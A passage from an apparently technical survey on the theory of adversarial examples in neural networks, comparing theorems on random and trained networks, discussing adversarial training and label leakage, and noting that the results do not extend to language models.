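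This vulnerability is also easy to remove. Smaller starting weights reduce the gradient outside the subspace in proportion. Regularisation that multiplies all weights by a factor slightly below 1 at each step also reduces it, because training adds nothing back to the weight components outside the subspace. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, for example, these components shrink by a factor of 78 in about 87,000 steps.

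Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network from smaller starting weights on digit images projected to 32 dimensions. The distance to the decision boundary grew outside the data subspace but hardly changed within it. So leftover random weights explain only some of the adversarial examples of trained networks.

The table compares what the five theorems assume and guarantee.

| Result | What replaces random weights | Inputs covered | Perturbation size | Probability |
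|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | closeness to the random start | an input fixed in advance | bounded for fixed γ and C₀ | 1 − γ over starting weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | closeness to the random start | n inputs fixed in advance | no claim that the sign flips | tends to one for fixed n |
| Vardi and colleagues | stationarity in the margin problem | training inputs | constant · √(d/n)/c | certain, given the dataset |
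| Frei and colleagues | stationarity in the margin problem | new inputs from the clusters | constant · √(d/k)/c | 1 − δ over training sets, 1 − q over inputs |
| Melamed and colleagues | untouched random components | an input in the data subspace | proportional to \|f(x)\| | 1 − 5(m·exp(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d) over starting weights |

### Adversarial training as counter-evidence

Adversarial training partly works in practice, which it could not do if vulnerability were unavoidable in high dimension. The best CIFAR-10 model in Zhang and Evans's comparison kept an accuracy of 66% under pixel changes of 8/255.

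Such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. If a typical pixel value is about 0.55, this is 5.7% of the image's length, which corresponds to ε ≈ 3.2 for an input of length √d. For an attack of this size, the limiting formula for wide random ReLU networks, adjusted for a step along the signs of the gradient, predicts a failure rate of about 1%. The comparison with the trained model is rough, because that model has ten classes and the formula is for two, but this difference cannot explain the gap between 1% and the trained model's 66%.

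*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) supports this with theory outside the lazy regime. It proves that, for data with a particular structure, a two-layer network reaches a non-robust solution under standard training and a robust one under adversarial training. It also discusses work in which standard training alone achieves robustness, through the same bias towards large margins to which Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues attribute vulnerability. The effect of this bias therefore depends on the data, and we cannot infer what happens with photographs from a theorem for nearly perpendicular clusters.

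Resistance to one gradient step is weak evidence of robustness, because stronger attacks quickly defeated most proposed defences, as Wang and colleagues note. One cause is label leakage, which Kurakin and colleagues described in 2017. A single-step attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. Zhang and colleagues made this precise for random and lazily trained networks with their separability theorem. A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can learn to read the label from the perturbation, so it may classify those examples correctly while its decision boundary stays close to the original images.

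A network can also resist a single gradient step because its gradient at x poorly predicts its behaviour nearby, as in the random-feature models with heavy-tailed weights. For very wide random two-layer ReLU networks, we could show that no attack does much better than one gradient step. No comparable result exists for adversarially trained networks, so the fraction of inputs on which a single step fails may be much larger than the fraction that are safe.

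### What the theorems can and cannot be used for

The bounds for random weights suggest that vulnerability originates at initialization. A wide network of moderate depth starts training with adversarial examples near almost every input, so any later robustness must come from training. The theorem of Melamed and colleagues shows that this vulnerability persists wherever training on the data leaves the weights unchanged. The lazy-training result shows that small changes to the weights are not enough to remove it when the dimension is large.

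The probabilities in these bounds are over random weights, whereas a deployed model's weights come from training. The bounds are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how often an attack will fail on a deployed model, even if someone computes all the constants. The theorems on trained networks are not a substitute, because they cover only two-layer networks on idealised data, and most leave a constant unspecified.

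Estimating the failure rate of a particular attack on a network whose weights have all been trained requires running the attack on new inputs. With 10,000 independent test images, the estimate's standard error is at most half a percentage point.

None of the theorems discussed here covers language models. They concern networks that assign a list of real numbers to one of two classes, and they allow the attacker to change every number slightly. The input to a language model is a sequence of discrete tokens, so an attacker who can only edit the text cannot take a short step along the gradient. The layers that combine information across tokens also differ from the fully connected and convolutional layers in the proofs.
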